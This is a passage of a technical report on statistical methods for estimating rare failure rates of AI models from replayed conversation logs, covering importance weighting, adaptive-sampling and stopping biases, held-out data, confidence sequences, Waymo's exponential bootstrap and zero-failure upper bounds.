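### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Let A be the average over all replays of the weight times the verdict, B the average weight, and R = A/B the self-normalised estimate. If the proposals cover every context, the martingale argument gives E[A] = θ and E[B] = 1, even when the proposals change. Since A = RB,

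E[R] − θ = E[R] − E[RB] = E[(R − θ)(1 − B)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most the root-mean-square error of R times the standard deviation of B. With a defensive share of λ, the standard deviation of B is at most √((1/λ − 1)/n). The error of R also shrinks like 1/√n when the weights have a cap, so the bias shrinks like 1/n.

By this bound, the bias matters little when the developer replays contexts with capped weights. With a uniform share of a half and 40,000 replays, the bias is at most 0.5 per cent of the estimate's typical error. In the first round of the example with dose questions and deletion tasks, the leading term of the bias is about 0.01 per cent of θ, while the chance error is 21 per cent.

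Delyon and Portier also prove asymptotic normality for self-normalised estimates, and recommend them even when the developer could use plain weights. In *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Carter, Elvira and Whitammer (2026) train a neural network to choose each new proposal. They use only self-normalised estimates because they know the target distribution only up to a constant factor. The bound depends on the cap, so it gives little protection when a developer reweights long responses by token probabilities and a single response can hold nearly all the weight.

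### Weighting by the mixture of all rounds

Mixture weights make estimates more stable when the proposals are fixed. If the proposals adapt, a sampled failure can change a later proposal, which is then used to compute that failure's weight. The proposal no longer cancels in the expected value, so the estimate can be biased.

Suppose A and B are equally common groups, only A can fail, and it does so 10 per cent of the time, so θ is 0.05. The first draw picks A with probability 0.5. If that draw fails, the second picks A with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.5 again. Plain weights give 0.05 on average. With mixture weights, A's average probability over the two draws is 0.7 after a failure and 0.5 otherwise, so the expected estimate is

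0.05 × (0.5/0.7) × (1 + 0.09)/2 + 0.95 × 0.05/2 ≈ 0.043,

about 14 per cent too low. The failure makes A more likely in the next draw, which reduces the failure's own weight.

One failure changes the next proposal much less when the rounds are larger. For the two rounds of 20,000 replays in the earlier example, a similar calculation gives a bias of roughly 0.2 per cent, compared with a chance error of about 10 per cent.

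Delyon and Portier's proof doesn't cover mixture weights because the errors no longer form a martingale. Marchant and Rubinstein wrote in 2020 that they knew of no proof of asymptotic normality. Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2014), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, prove consistency, but they had to change the procedure. The original fits each new proposal to all the earlier samples, using mixture weights. The modified version has two stages:

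1. In each round, draw N_t samples from the current proposal, give them plain weights, and fit the next proposal to this round's samples alone.
2. After the last round, give every sample from every round a mixture weight and calculate the estimate.

The proof requires that the best setting of the proposal be an average under the target distribution, and that plain importance sampling could estimate this average with finite variance from any proposal in the family. The quantity of interest must meet a similar condition near the best proposal. The number of samples per round, N_t, must also grow fast enough for the sum of 1/N_t to be finite. Rounds of 1,000, 4,000, 9,000 and so on grow fast enough, but equal rounds and rounds of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on do not. Under these conditions, the estimate converges to the true value as the number of rounds grows, though it can still be biased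 after any finite number of rounds.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Convergence Rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with Recycling Schemes*, say that the original procedure still lacks a convergence proof, although the two versions have performed similarly in experiments. They prove a convergence rate for the modified version and show that the rate is faster with evenly spread points than with random ones. The faster rate requires a smooth function, so it would not apply to yes-or-no verdicts.

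A developer can avoid the problem by using plain weights within each round and combining the rounds with coefficients fixed in advance. In the example with 20,000 replays per round, coefficients of a quarter for the first round and three quarters for the second reduce the error from 12 to about 10 per cent. Mixture weights give about the same error.

Choosing the coefficients from the results would reintroduce bias. Suppose two equal rounds, in which all failures have the same weight, produce 5 and 15 failures. The computed variance is proportional to the number of failures, so the round that happened to find fewer looks more precise. Making the coefficients inversely proportional to the variances gives the first round a coefficient of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The combined estimate is then 7.5 failures per round, instead of the 10 that equal coefficients would give.

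### What has to grow for the guarantees to hold

Proofs that adaptive sampling is consistent differ in which quantity they let grow. Some older proofs fix the number of rounds and let each round get larger. Delyon and Portier object that this misses the nature of adaptive sampling, in which the proposal keeps changing. They let the total number of samples grow, with rounds of any size, and Marin and colleagues let the number of rounds grow. All of these proofs assume that the quantity being estimated stays fixed.

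If a developer tests ever safer models, the failure rate θ may fall as fast as the number of replays n grows. Counting is consistent for any fixed θ, but if θ is always 3/n, the expected number of failures is 3 at every sample size. The chance of finding none then stays at about 5 per cent, and the relative error at about 58 per cent. The absolute error still tends to zero, but it would also do so if the developer always reported a rate of zero.

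Adaptation doesn't automatically help. If the developer draws the first half of the sample uniformly, it has a 22 per cent chance of finding no failures, in which case it learns nothing about where to draw the second half. The guarantee from a defensive mixture holds for any way of adapting, but it only bounds the relative error at 1/√(λnθ), the error that counting would achieve with λn replays. In the example with 40,000 replays, this bound is 213 per cent, while the actual error is about 12 per cent. The actual error is smaller because the risk score happened to identify the right groups, which no theorem about adaptation can guarantee.

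Wang and colleagues' results also assume fixed payoffs. UCB1 needs about 2 log T/Δ² draws of a less productive option, where Δ is the gap between that option's average and the best one. If two groups' failure rates differ by 10 in a million, the formula gives more than 200 billion draws, so it is of little use for a test with a million replays. Wang and colleagues conjecture how the bias behaves when the gaps shrink, but leave the proof for later work.

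Other quantities that depend on rare failures have the same problem. Marchant and Rubinstein consider recall, the share of true positives that a classifier catches. Estimating a recall of s with a standard error of w takes about s(1 − s)/(w²θ) labelled examples under uniform sampling, where θ is the failure rate. If a grader catches 90 per cent of failures and the developer wants a standard error of 5 percentage points, the sample must include about 36 true failures. At one failure in a million, that requires about 36 million carefully labelled responses.

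### Biases that more sampling doesn't remove

The proof that plain weights are unbiased assumes that the developer knows the right probabilities and that the grader's verdicts are correct. If not, the estimate converges to

Σ D_log(c) · [q(c)/q_rec(c)] · m(c),

where the sum covers only the contexts that the proposal can reach. D_log is the distribution of logged contexts, q_rec is the recorded selection probability, q is the actual one, and m(c) is the probability that the grader flags the response.

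More replays reduce the estimate's variance but don't change the bias from missing contexts, changed contexts or the grader.

Recorded probabilities can be wrong even when the sampling code is correct. Suppose 20 per cent of long agent tasks time out before anyone can grade them, and the developer leaves them out but still divides by the planned number of replays. The actual probability of getting a graded result is then 20 per cent lower than the recorded one. If failing runs are at least as likely to time out as others, the estimate of how much these tasks contribute to the failure rate is at least 20 per cent too low. Removing duplicate conversations after the draw has a similar effect. The developer can correct for timeouts only if it knows how likely a run was to time out and whether that depends on the verdict.

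Adaptive sampling can also make a grader's mistakes more harmful. If the grader often raises false alarms on medical questions, for example, the procedure will record many apparent failures there and replay more medical questions. With plain weights, these extra replays don't add to the bias that the false alarms already cause, but they leave fewer replays for finding real failures.

### Stopping when the estimate looks good

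The martingale argument requires the developer to fix the number of replays, n, in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 in a million, and a developer plans up to a million uniform replays, checks the running estimate after every 100,000, and stops as soon as the estimate falls below 5 in a million. Each batch of 100,000 contains one failure on average.

The first batch has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case the developer stops and reports zero. Over all ten checks, the chance of stopping with an estimate below 5 in a million is about 45 per cent. If the developer always completed the million replays, the chance of such a low estimate would be about 3 per cent. The average reported rate is 6.4 in a million instead of 10.

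The average estimate is too low, even though total failures divided by total replays would converge to the true rate over many repetitions of the whole test. The developer reports one estimate per test, so a short test that happens to find unusually few failures counts as much as a long one. Raising the maximum number of replays would barely reduce this bias, because most of the early stops happen after the first batch.

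Wang and colleagues trace this problem to work from 1952 on samples whose size depends on the data, and cite work from 1990 on simulations in which a fixed computing budget determines how many runs finish. If failing agent runs take longer than successful ones, a developer with a fixed amount of computing time could have the same problem without ever looking at the estimate. The developer can avoid the bias by fixing the number of replays, or can use intervals that remain valid whenever it stops.

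Choosing among several models by their estimated failure rates causes a related bias. Suppose five release candidates each have a true failure rate of 10 in a million, and the developer replays a million contexts with each. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 6.5 in a million. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but selecting the lowest introduces a bias, so the developer should test the chosen model again on fresh replays before reporting its failure rate.

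### When the new model has trained on the logs

So far we have held the new model's failure probabilities fixed and changed only the sampling. But developers also train their next models on logged conversations. If the new model was trained on the conversations the developer later replays, its failure probabilities depend on the log.

Write f_L(c) for the failure probability of a model trained on log L. Replays of the log estimate

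(1/N) Σ f_L(c), summed over the N contexts in L,

while the failure rate in deployment is Σ D(c) f_L(c). For a model that had never seen the log, the first quantity would equal the second on average. For a model that trained on the log, it need not, because training changed the model's behaviour most directly in those very contexts. The martingale argument still holds, but it shows that the estimate is unbiased for the failure rate on the log.

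Suppose one context in 100,000 is dangerous. The developer finds the dangerous contexts in its log and trains the new model to handle them. The model then fails on 5 per cent of the dangerous contexts it trained on and on 30 per cent of new ones. Replaying the log gives a failure rate of 0.5 in a million, while the rate in deployment is 3 in a million. With more replays, the estimate converges to 0.5 in a million rather than to the deployment rate.

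The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the developer trains the new model to imitate logged responses that include failures, the model may repeat those failures more often in the contexts where it learned them than in others.

A larger log doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In this example, a log of 100 million contexts would contain only about 1,000 dangerous ones, and those mainly determine how well the training carries over to new dangerous contexts. A model's average performance could be almost identical on old and new conversations even if its rare failure rates on them differ sixfold.

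Reweighting old responses is even more sensitive to overlap. If training on a 500-token logged response makes each of its tokens 1 per cent more likely than the tokens of a similar response outside the log, the whole response becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely, so its importance weight is about 145 times too large. If the developer trained the model to avoid that response, its weight would be too small.

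Inverse-probability weights can't correct the bias from adapting a model to a fixed log, because no known ratio relates the model's behaviour on old contexts to its behaviour on new ones. The weights can be used when sampling adapts, since the developer knows the probability of each selection and can divide by it. Nie and colleagues distinguish between adaptive data collection, in which results determine what data come next, and adaptive data analysis, in which the data are fixed and the analyst's choices depend on them.

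The developer can fix this problem by setting aside some logged conversations at random before training and using them for nothing that could change the model. Once training is over, f is fixed and the held-out contexts are draws from D that are independent of the model. The average of f over them therefore equals θ in expectation, and the martingale argument applies again. The developer can still train the risk score on held-out conversations, because the score affects only the selection probabilities, which the weights cancel.

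The held-out part has to be large, because replaying the same contexts more often can't make up for having few of them. If the developer holds out 10 million contexts and one in 100,000 is dangerous, about 100 will be dangerous. Their number varies by chance, which alone causes a relative error of about 10 per cent. With 1 million held-out contexts, that error would be about 32 per cent.

The developer should split the log by user or by whole conversation, because splitting by message can put one turn of a conversation in training and the next in the test. Holding out all conversations after a certain date may be even better. People will keep sending popular prompts that the model has trained on, so a test that excludes every near-copy of a training conversation could be harder than the real deployment. Recent conversations are also likely to be more similar to those in the new deployment.

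Williams and colleagues took their contexts from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so a developer that samples this way has to keep its training and test conversations separate. The 2.5-fold limit they found on context mismatch would include any effect of training on the older contexts, but it applies to behaviours far more common than one in a million.

If the developer retrains the model to fix failures found on a held-out log, the new model depends on that log as well. To test the new model, the developer needs conversations that played no part in either round of training.

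## Confidence intervals and upper bounds for a rare failure rate

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a range of failure rates that are plausible given the data, as well as a single estimate. The usual 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the standard error computed from the sample is about right. When failures are rare, both assumptions can be badly wrong, even if the developer never changes the sampling.

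Suppose a uniform sample should contain 3 failures on average. If the developer finds k failures, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number is k ± 1.96√k. This interval contains only zero when k is 0 and ends at 2.96 when k is 1, so it misses the true value of 3 in both cases. One of these two outcomes occurs about 20 per cent of the time, so the interval misses about four times as often as it should, nearly always by being too low. Even with 10 expected failures, the whole interval lies below the true value in about 7 per cent of samples, instead of the intended 2.5 per cent.

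### How early luck changes the spread

Adaptive sampling can also make an estimate's spread unpredictable, even though inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased by the argument in the previous section. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* by Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) illustrates this with two treatments that work equally well. The experimenter divides the first half of the trial evenly between them, then gives 90 per cent of the second half to whichever has the better average so far.

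A draw made with probability e has a weight of 1/e, and here it contributes a variance proportional to 1/e. In the first half, 1/e is 2 for each treatment. In the second half, it is 1.1 for the treatment that was ahead and 10 for the one that was behind. Averaged over the whole trial, the variance is about 1.6 after a lucky start and 6 after an unlucky one, so chance differences in the first half can double the standard error. The estimate's distribution is a mixture of the two cases, with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues simulated trials with a million draws each, and the distribution was still not normal. A lower limit on the selection probabilities, such as the one a defensive mixture provides, does not prevent this, since no probability in the example falls below 10 per cent.

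Dividing each error by the standard error computed from the same run removes most of the distortion in this mild example, but it did not in experiments with three equally good treatments. A developer would face the same difficulty with several equally risky groups of contexts, because the sampling tends to concentrate on whichever group happens to fail first.

### Adaptive weighting

Hadad and colleagues correct for early luck by giving some draws less influence on the average. To estimate the failure rate of one group of contexts, a developer would proceed as follows:

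1. Before replay t, record e_t, the probability that it will come from this group.
2. Predict the group's failure rate from the earlier replays, and call the prediction m_t.
3. If the replay comes from the group, give it the score Γ_t = m_t + (verdict − m_t)/e_t, where the verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If it comes from elsewhere, the score is m_t.
4. Choose a weight h_t for the score, using only what was known before the replay, so that h_t²/e_t adds up to the same total in every run. The simplest choice is h_t = √e_t.
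5. Calculate the estimate Σ h_t Γ_t / Σ h_t and its standard error, √(Σ h_t² (Γ_t − estimate)²) / Σ h_t.

The expected value of each score is the group's true failure rate, however bad the prediction is. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e_t, so with weights h_t = √e_t, every replay adds about the same variance to the weighted sum. Early luck then affects only the divisor, Σ h_t, which the developer knows. Dividing by it scales the error and the standard error equally, so their ratio is close to normal. In the example with two treatments, after an unlucky start, the weights also reduce the variance from 6 to about 3.8.

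The method is slightly biased because Σ h_t depends on earlier results, but the bias vanishes as the sample grows. Hadad and colleagues prove that the ratio's distribution approaches a normal distribution under three main conditions on the weights. The effective number of observations must grow without limit, the total variance must settle at a predictable value, and no small set of scores may dominate. The prediction m_t must also converge, and either its limit must be correct or e_t must converge too. Their weighting schemes satisfy the three main conditions if e_t falls no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. A defensive mixture with a fixed uniform share meets this requirement for any group in the log.

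They tested the method on three treatments with up to 100,000 draws. The weighted intervals contained the true value in roughly the intended share of runs (their coverage). Intervals around plain averages contained it far too rarely when the treatments were equally or almost equally good. Unweighted inverse-probability estimates were unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. A second weighting scheme, which gives even less weight to draws made when e_t was low, produced narrower intervals than h_t = √e_t.

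The normal approximation worked even when one treatment was clearly the worst and received only about 50 draws, because the noise in these outcomes was spread evenly between −1 and 1 and averaged out quickly. But if a group fails 1 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of samples of 50 replays will contain no failures. Every score in those samples would be zero, and so would the standard error. Adaptive weighting does not correct for this shortage of failures, although it does correct for early luck.

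Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to selection probabilities that depend on the context. They use the probabilities to predict each score's variance, v, and weight the score by either 1/√v or 1/v. Weighting by 1/v usually gives smaller errors, but their proof of normality covers only 1/√v. The proof requires the selection probabilities to fall more slowly than 1/√t, and their inverses to behave the same way from run to run in the long term. If the developer calculates v separately for each context, the proof needs a stricter version of this condition.

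In simulations with four treatments and 7,000 observations, the weighted intervals had the intended 95 per cent coverage when the best treatment depended on the context, and they were more precise than unweighted ones. When all the treatments were equally good, only the intervals using weights averaged over contexts achieved that coverage. The second case is more like a developer's log with several equally risky groups. The simulations also let the selection probabilities fall faster than the proof allows, so the coverage is encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee it.

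A developer that did not record its selection probabilities can't use either method. *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* (Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that corrects group averages without those probabilities, reducing bias but increasing variance. Hadad and colleagues found that this method's intervals had correct coverage but that its variance was much higher than their own method's.

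### Intervals that allow repeated looks

An ordinary confidence interval is invalid if a developer stops testing as soon as its estimate looks good, because the interval's guarantee applies only to a sample size fixed in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one for each sample size. In at least 95 per cent of runs, every interval in the series contains the true value. The developer can therefore check the interval after every replay and stop for any reason. The point estimate when testing stops may still be biased, but the interval remains valid.

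This guarantee makes the intervals wider. An ordinary interval shrinks like 1/√n, while common confidence sequences shrink like √(log log n/n) or √(log n/n). In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) reduce the cost by giving up validity beyond a planned maximum. Their simplest interval is the estimate plus or minus kσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation and k depends on how long the developer wants to keep looking. Evaluating their formula for 95 per cent intervals gives approximately:

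| When the developer may look | k | Extra width | Extra samples for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1.96 | none | none |
| Any time from n to 2n | 2.53 | 29% | 67% |
| Any time from n to 10n | 2.84 | 45% | 110% |
| Any time from n to 100n | 3.07 | 57% | 145% |

Another version is most precise at the end of the test. For a tenfold range, it is about 14 per cent wider than an ordinary interval at the planned maximum, but about 3.6 times as wide at the first look. This suits a developer that expects to finish the test but wants to be able to stop early if the model turns out to be very unsafe.

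These figures assume a normal distribution from the first look onwards, so the sample must already contain many failures by then. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences*, a 2021 paper on intervals that need no planned maximum sample size, also relies on large samples. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) found that most errors in experiments with such intervals occurred early, a period that may cover a developer's whole test when failures are rare.

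Some confidence intervals are valid at every sample size, but the simplest are far too wide for rare failures. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that a standard example, Hoeffding's interval, is based on the largest possible variance for an outcome between 0 and 1, which is 1/4. For a failure rate of 10 in a million, the actual variance is about 25,000 times smaller. After a million replays, Hoeffding's interval still extends about 1,360 in a million on either side of the estimate.

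*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence sequences for reweighted data. Their width depends on how much the weighted results actually vary. The proposal may change in response to earlier results, and the analyst doesn't need to know the largest possible weight. In the paper's example, a trial assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but 1/1,000 to a small high-risk group. Most weights are 5, so an interval based on the maximum of 1,000 would be needlessly wide.

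### Waymo's intervals for rare driving events

Waymo faces the closest practical counterpart to an AI developer's problem. In *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with logs of tens of millions of miles of driving. They select the more interesting stretches, simulate new software on them, and send a sample of the suspicious results to human reviewers. Each confirmed event gets a weight of 1/p, where p is its probability of passing both rounds of selection, and the sum of the weights estimates the event rate.

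The Poisson bootstrap is an unreliable way to get an interval when reviewers confirm no events. It multiplies each observed weight by a random whole number with mean 1, adds up the results, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the total varies. With no confirmed events, every total is zero, so the interval contains only zero. In simulations with very small review budgets, its 90 per cent intervals missed the true rate nearly 100 per cent of the time.

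Chen and colleagues propose the exponential bootstrap instead, which multiplies each weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For the upper limit only, it adds one imaginary event with its own weight, the "next weight". The method is based on a process in which events arrive at random, on average one per unit of time, so the gaps between arrivals are exponentially distributed. If x events have arrived when the process stops, the stopping time lies between the arrivals of events x and x + 1. The lower limit corresponds to stopping just after event x, and the upper limit to stopping just before event x + 1. When all the weights are equal, this method gives the exact interval for a Poisson count.

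Chen and colleagues also require that adding a new type of event must not lower either limit, because the total rate can't be lower than the rate of one of its parts. Some established methods break this rule. For example, 100 events with a weight of 1 give a 90 per cent interval from 84 to 118. If one event of another type with a weight of 100 is added, the standard gamma interval, a common method for weighted counts, runs from 68 to 565. The lower limit falls although the estimated rate has doubled. Chen and colleagues' method gives 103 to 576. In all their examples of the fault, the lower limit falls, but a developer reporting rates for several kinds of failure would want the rule to hold for the upper limit too.

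When failures are few, the upper limit depends largely on the choice of next weight. The largest weight the design allows would be the safest choice, but Chen and colleagues say it often makes the limit too high to be useful. They use the largest weight they observed or an estimate of the root-mean-square weight, whichever is greater. They calculate that estimate by assuming that an event's selection probability is proportional to its true risk raised to a power γ. A γ of 0.5 gives the square-root rule, and a γ near 1 means sampling almost in proportion to risk.

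When γ was 0.1 or 0.5 and the analyst knew its value, the intervals had the intended coverage in most simulations. When the true γ was 0.9 but the analyst assumed 0.5, the intervals missed the true rate more than 35 per cent of the time at some small budgets, instead of the intended 10 per cent. Sampling that strongly favours suspicious cases finds many events, but their typical weight is then a poor guide to the weights of the events that the sampling missed.

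In Waymo's real data, reviewers confirmed 38 events of one type, with weights between 1 and 20, and one event of another type, with a weight of 385. The weights sum to about 615, although the paper's table gives the combined estimate as 385, the weight of the single event alone. The exponential bootstrap gives a 90 per cent interval from 226 to 2,060, while the Poisson bootstrap's upper limit is 1,372. Waymo fitted a γ of 0.9 to historical data, so even the higher limit may be less reliable than in the simulations with defensive sampling.

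### The bound after zero failures

If there are no failures, the exponential bootstrap's one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about three times the next weight. A developer can derive a similar limit without estimating that weight, as long as its sampling design puts a cap on every weight. Suppose no weight exceeds M, so that D(c)/q_t(c) ≤ M for every context c and every replay t. Then q_t(c) is at least D(c)/M, and the chance that replay t fails is

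Σ q_t(c) f(c) ≥ Σ D(c) f(c)/M = θ/M,

whatever happened in the earlier replays. Multiplying the chances of a good response over n replays gives

P(no failures) ≤ (1 − θ/M)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nθ/M).

If θ were greater than 3M/n, the probability of seeing no failures in n replays would be below e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. After n replays without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on θ is therefore about 3M/n. The proof uses only the cap M, so the developer may change the proposal as often as it likes.

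With a fixed number of replays, the same argument covers samples with a few failures. The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

A developer can also check the zero-failure limit repeatedly without reducing its 95 per cent confidence. A run with no failures after n replays had none earlier, so the limit can be too low at any check only if the first 3M/θ replays had no failures. The chance of that is at most 5 per cent. This guarantee doesn't cover a developer that switches to the limits for one or two failures when failures appear, because each switch adds another chance of error.

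The largest weight, M, is at least 1 because the weights average exactly 1 under the proposal. The limit is therefore at least 3/n, which n uniform replays would also give. To show without further assumptions that the failure rate is below one in 10 million, the developer needs at least 30 million replays with no failures, however good its risk score is.

Oversampling usually makes this limit worse. A defensive mixture with a uniform share of λ guarantees only a cap of M = 1/λ, so the limit is 3/(λn), the same as the uniform replays would give alone. If a developer draws a tenth of its responses from the target and the rest from a modified model, the cap is 10 and the limit is 30/n. To get a cap below 1 among the failures, the developer has to assume that certain contexts or responses can't fail.

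This is where the earlier limit of 3/5,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, on the low-risk failure rate comes from in the example with a high-risk and a low-risk group. Nearly all contexts are low-risk, so almost all of that limit carries over to the limit on θ. The high-risk group, with about 50 failures in 5,000 replays, adds only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The resulting limit on θ is about 60 times the point estimate. For both groups' limits to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the developer should calculate each at 97.5 per cent, which raises the limit on θ to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

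Dividing the 10,000 replays differently would not help much. Even with 9,990 low-risk replays, the low-risk limit would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 times the estimate. Sampling in proportion to risk would provide only 100 low-risk replays, and the limit would then be about 3 per cent, or 3,000 times the estimate.

### What assumptions buy

A developer can get a much lower limit by making an assumption about the failures it didn't see. For example, it might trust the risk score enough to assume that the model fails at most one-thousandth as often in low-risk contexts as in high-risk ones. The high-risk failure rate is at most about 1.3 per cent, so the low-risk rate is at most about 1.3 in 100,000, and the overall limit falls from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

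Waymo's method depends even more on the score being accurate. If the developer accepts the score's estimate that the model fails in one of every 10 million low-risk contexts, the exponential bootstrap gives an upper limit of about 1.3 in 100,000. But if the model fails in one of every 10,000 of those contexts, the true rate is about eight times that limit, and the developer would usually see no failures in the 5,000 low-risk replays that could reveal the error.

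Another option is a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that represents what the developer believed before the test. Suppose the prior for the low-risk rate is exponential with a mean of one in 100,000. After n replays without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit is

3/(n + 100,000).

The prior therefore counts as much as 100,000 replays without a failure. The upper limit is 3.0 in 100,000 before the test and 2.9 in 100,000 after 5,000 actual replays. Because the low limit comes almost entirely from the prior, the developer should report both figures. Hadad and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates can perform poorly when judged by how often they are right over repeated experiments.

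The developer could instead assume that failure rates change only gradually between models. If an older model failed 10 times in 100 million graded low-risk responses, its failure rate on such responses is at most about 1.7 in 10 million. If the new model is at most ten times as likely to fail on them, its low-risk rate is at most 1.7 in a million, and the overall limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. This uses the old logs efficiently, but the limit depends directly on the assumed factor of ten. The measured rate of extremism rose about fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. No factor would be large enough for a kind of failure that the older model never produced.

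### What to report with an estimate

Four numbers help a reader judge whether an interval depends on a few lucky or unlucky samples. The table lists them for Waymo's published weights and for the example with two risk groups.

| Number to report | Waymo's real data | Two-group example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by group | 38 and 1 | 50 high-risk, 0 low-risk |
| Largest weight among the failures | 385 | 0.002 |
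| Effective sample size of the failures | 2.5 out of 39 | 50 out of 50 |
| Share of the estimate from one sample | 63% | 2% |

The Waymo estimate is visibly fragile, because its 39 events carry about as much information as two or three equally weighted ones and a single event accounts for most of the total. The two-group estimate looks excellent on the last three numbers, and only the zero in the first row shows that something might be missing. The developer should therefore also report the number of replays in each group and the largest weight that the design allows. In the two-group example, that weight is 2, a thousand times the largest weight among the failures.

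Researchers in other fields already report some of these numbers. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* gives effective sample sizes of 705 to 785 for its proposed treatment policies, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The paper calculates these from all the patients, but a developer estimating a rare failure rate should calculate the effective sample size from only the failures, as in the table.

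A reader also needs to know whether the developer fixed the number of replays in advance, and what the upper limit would be without any assumptions about the risk score, the prior or the older models. If the limit is 1.3 in 100,000 with such assumptions and 60 in 100,000 without them, the developer should publish both.
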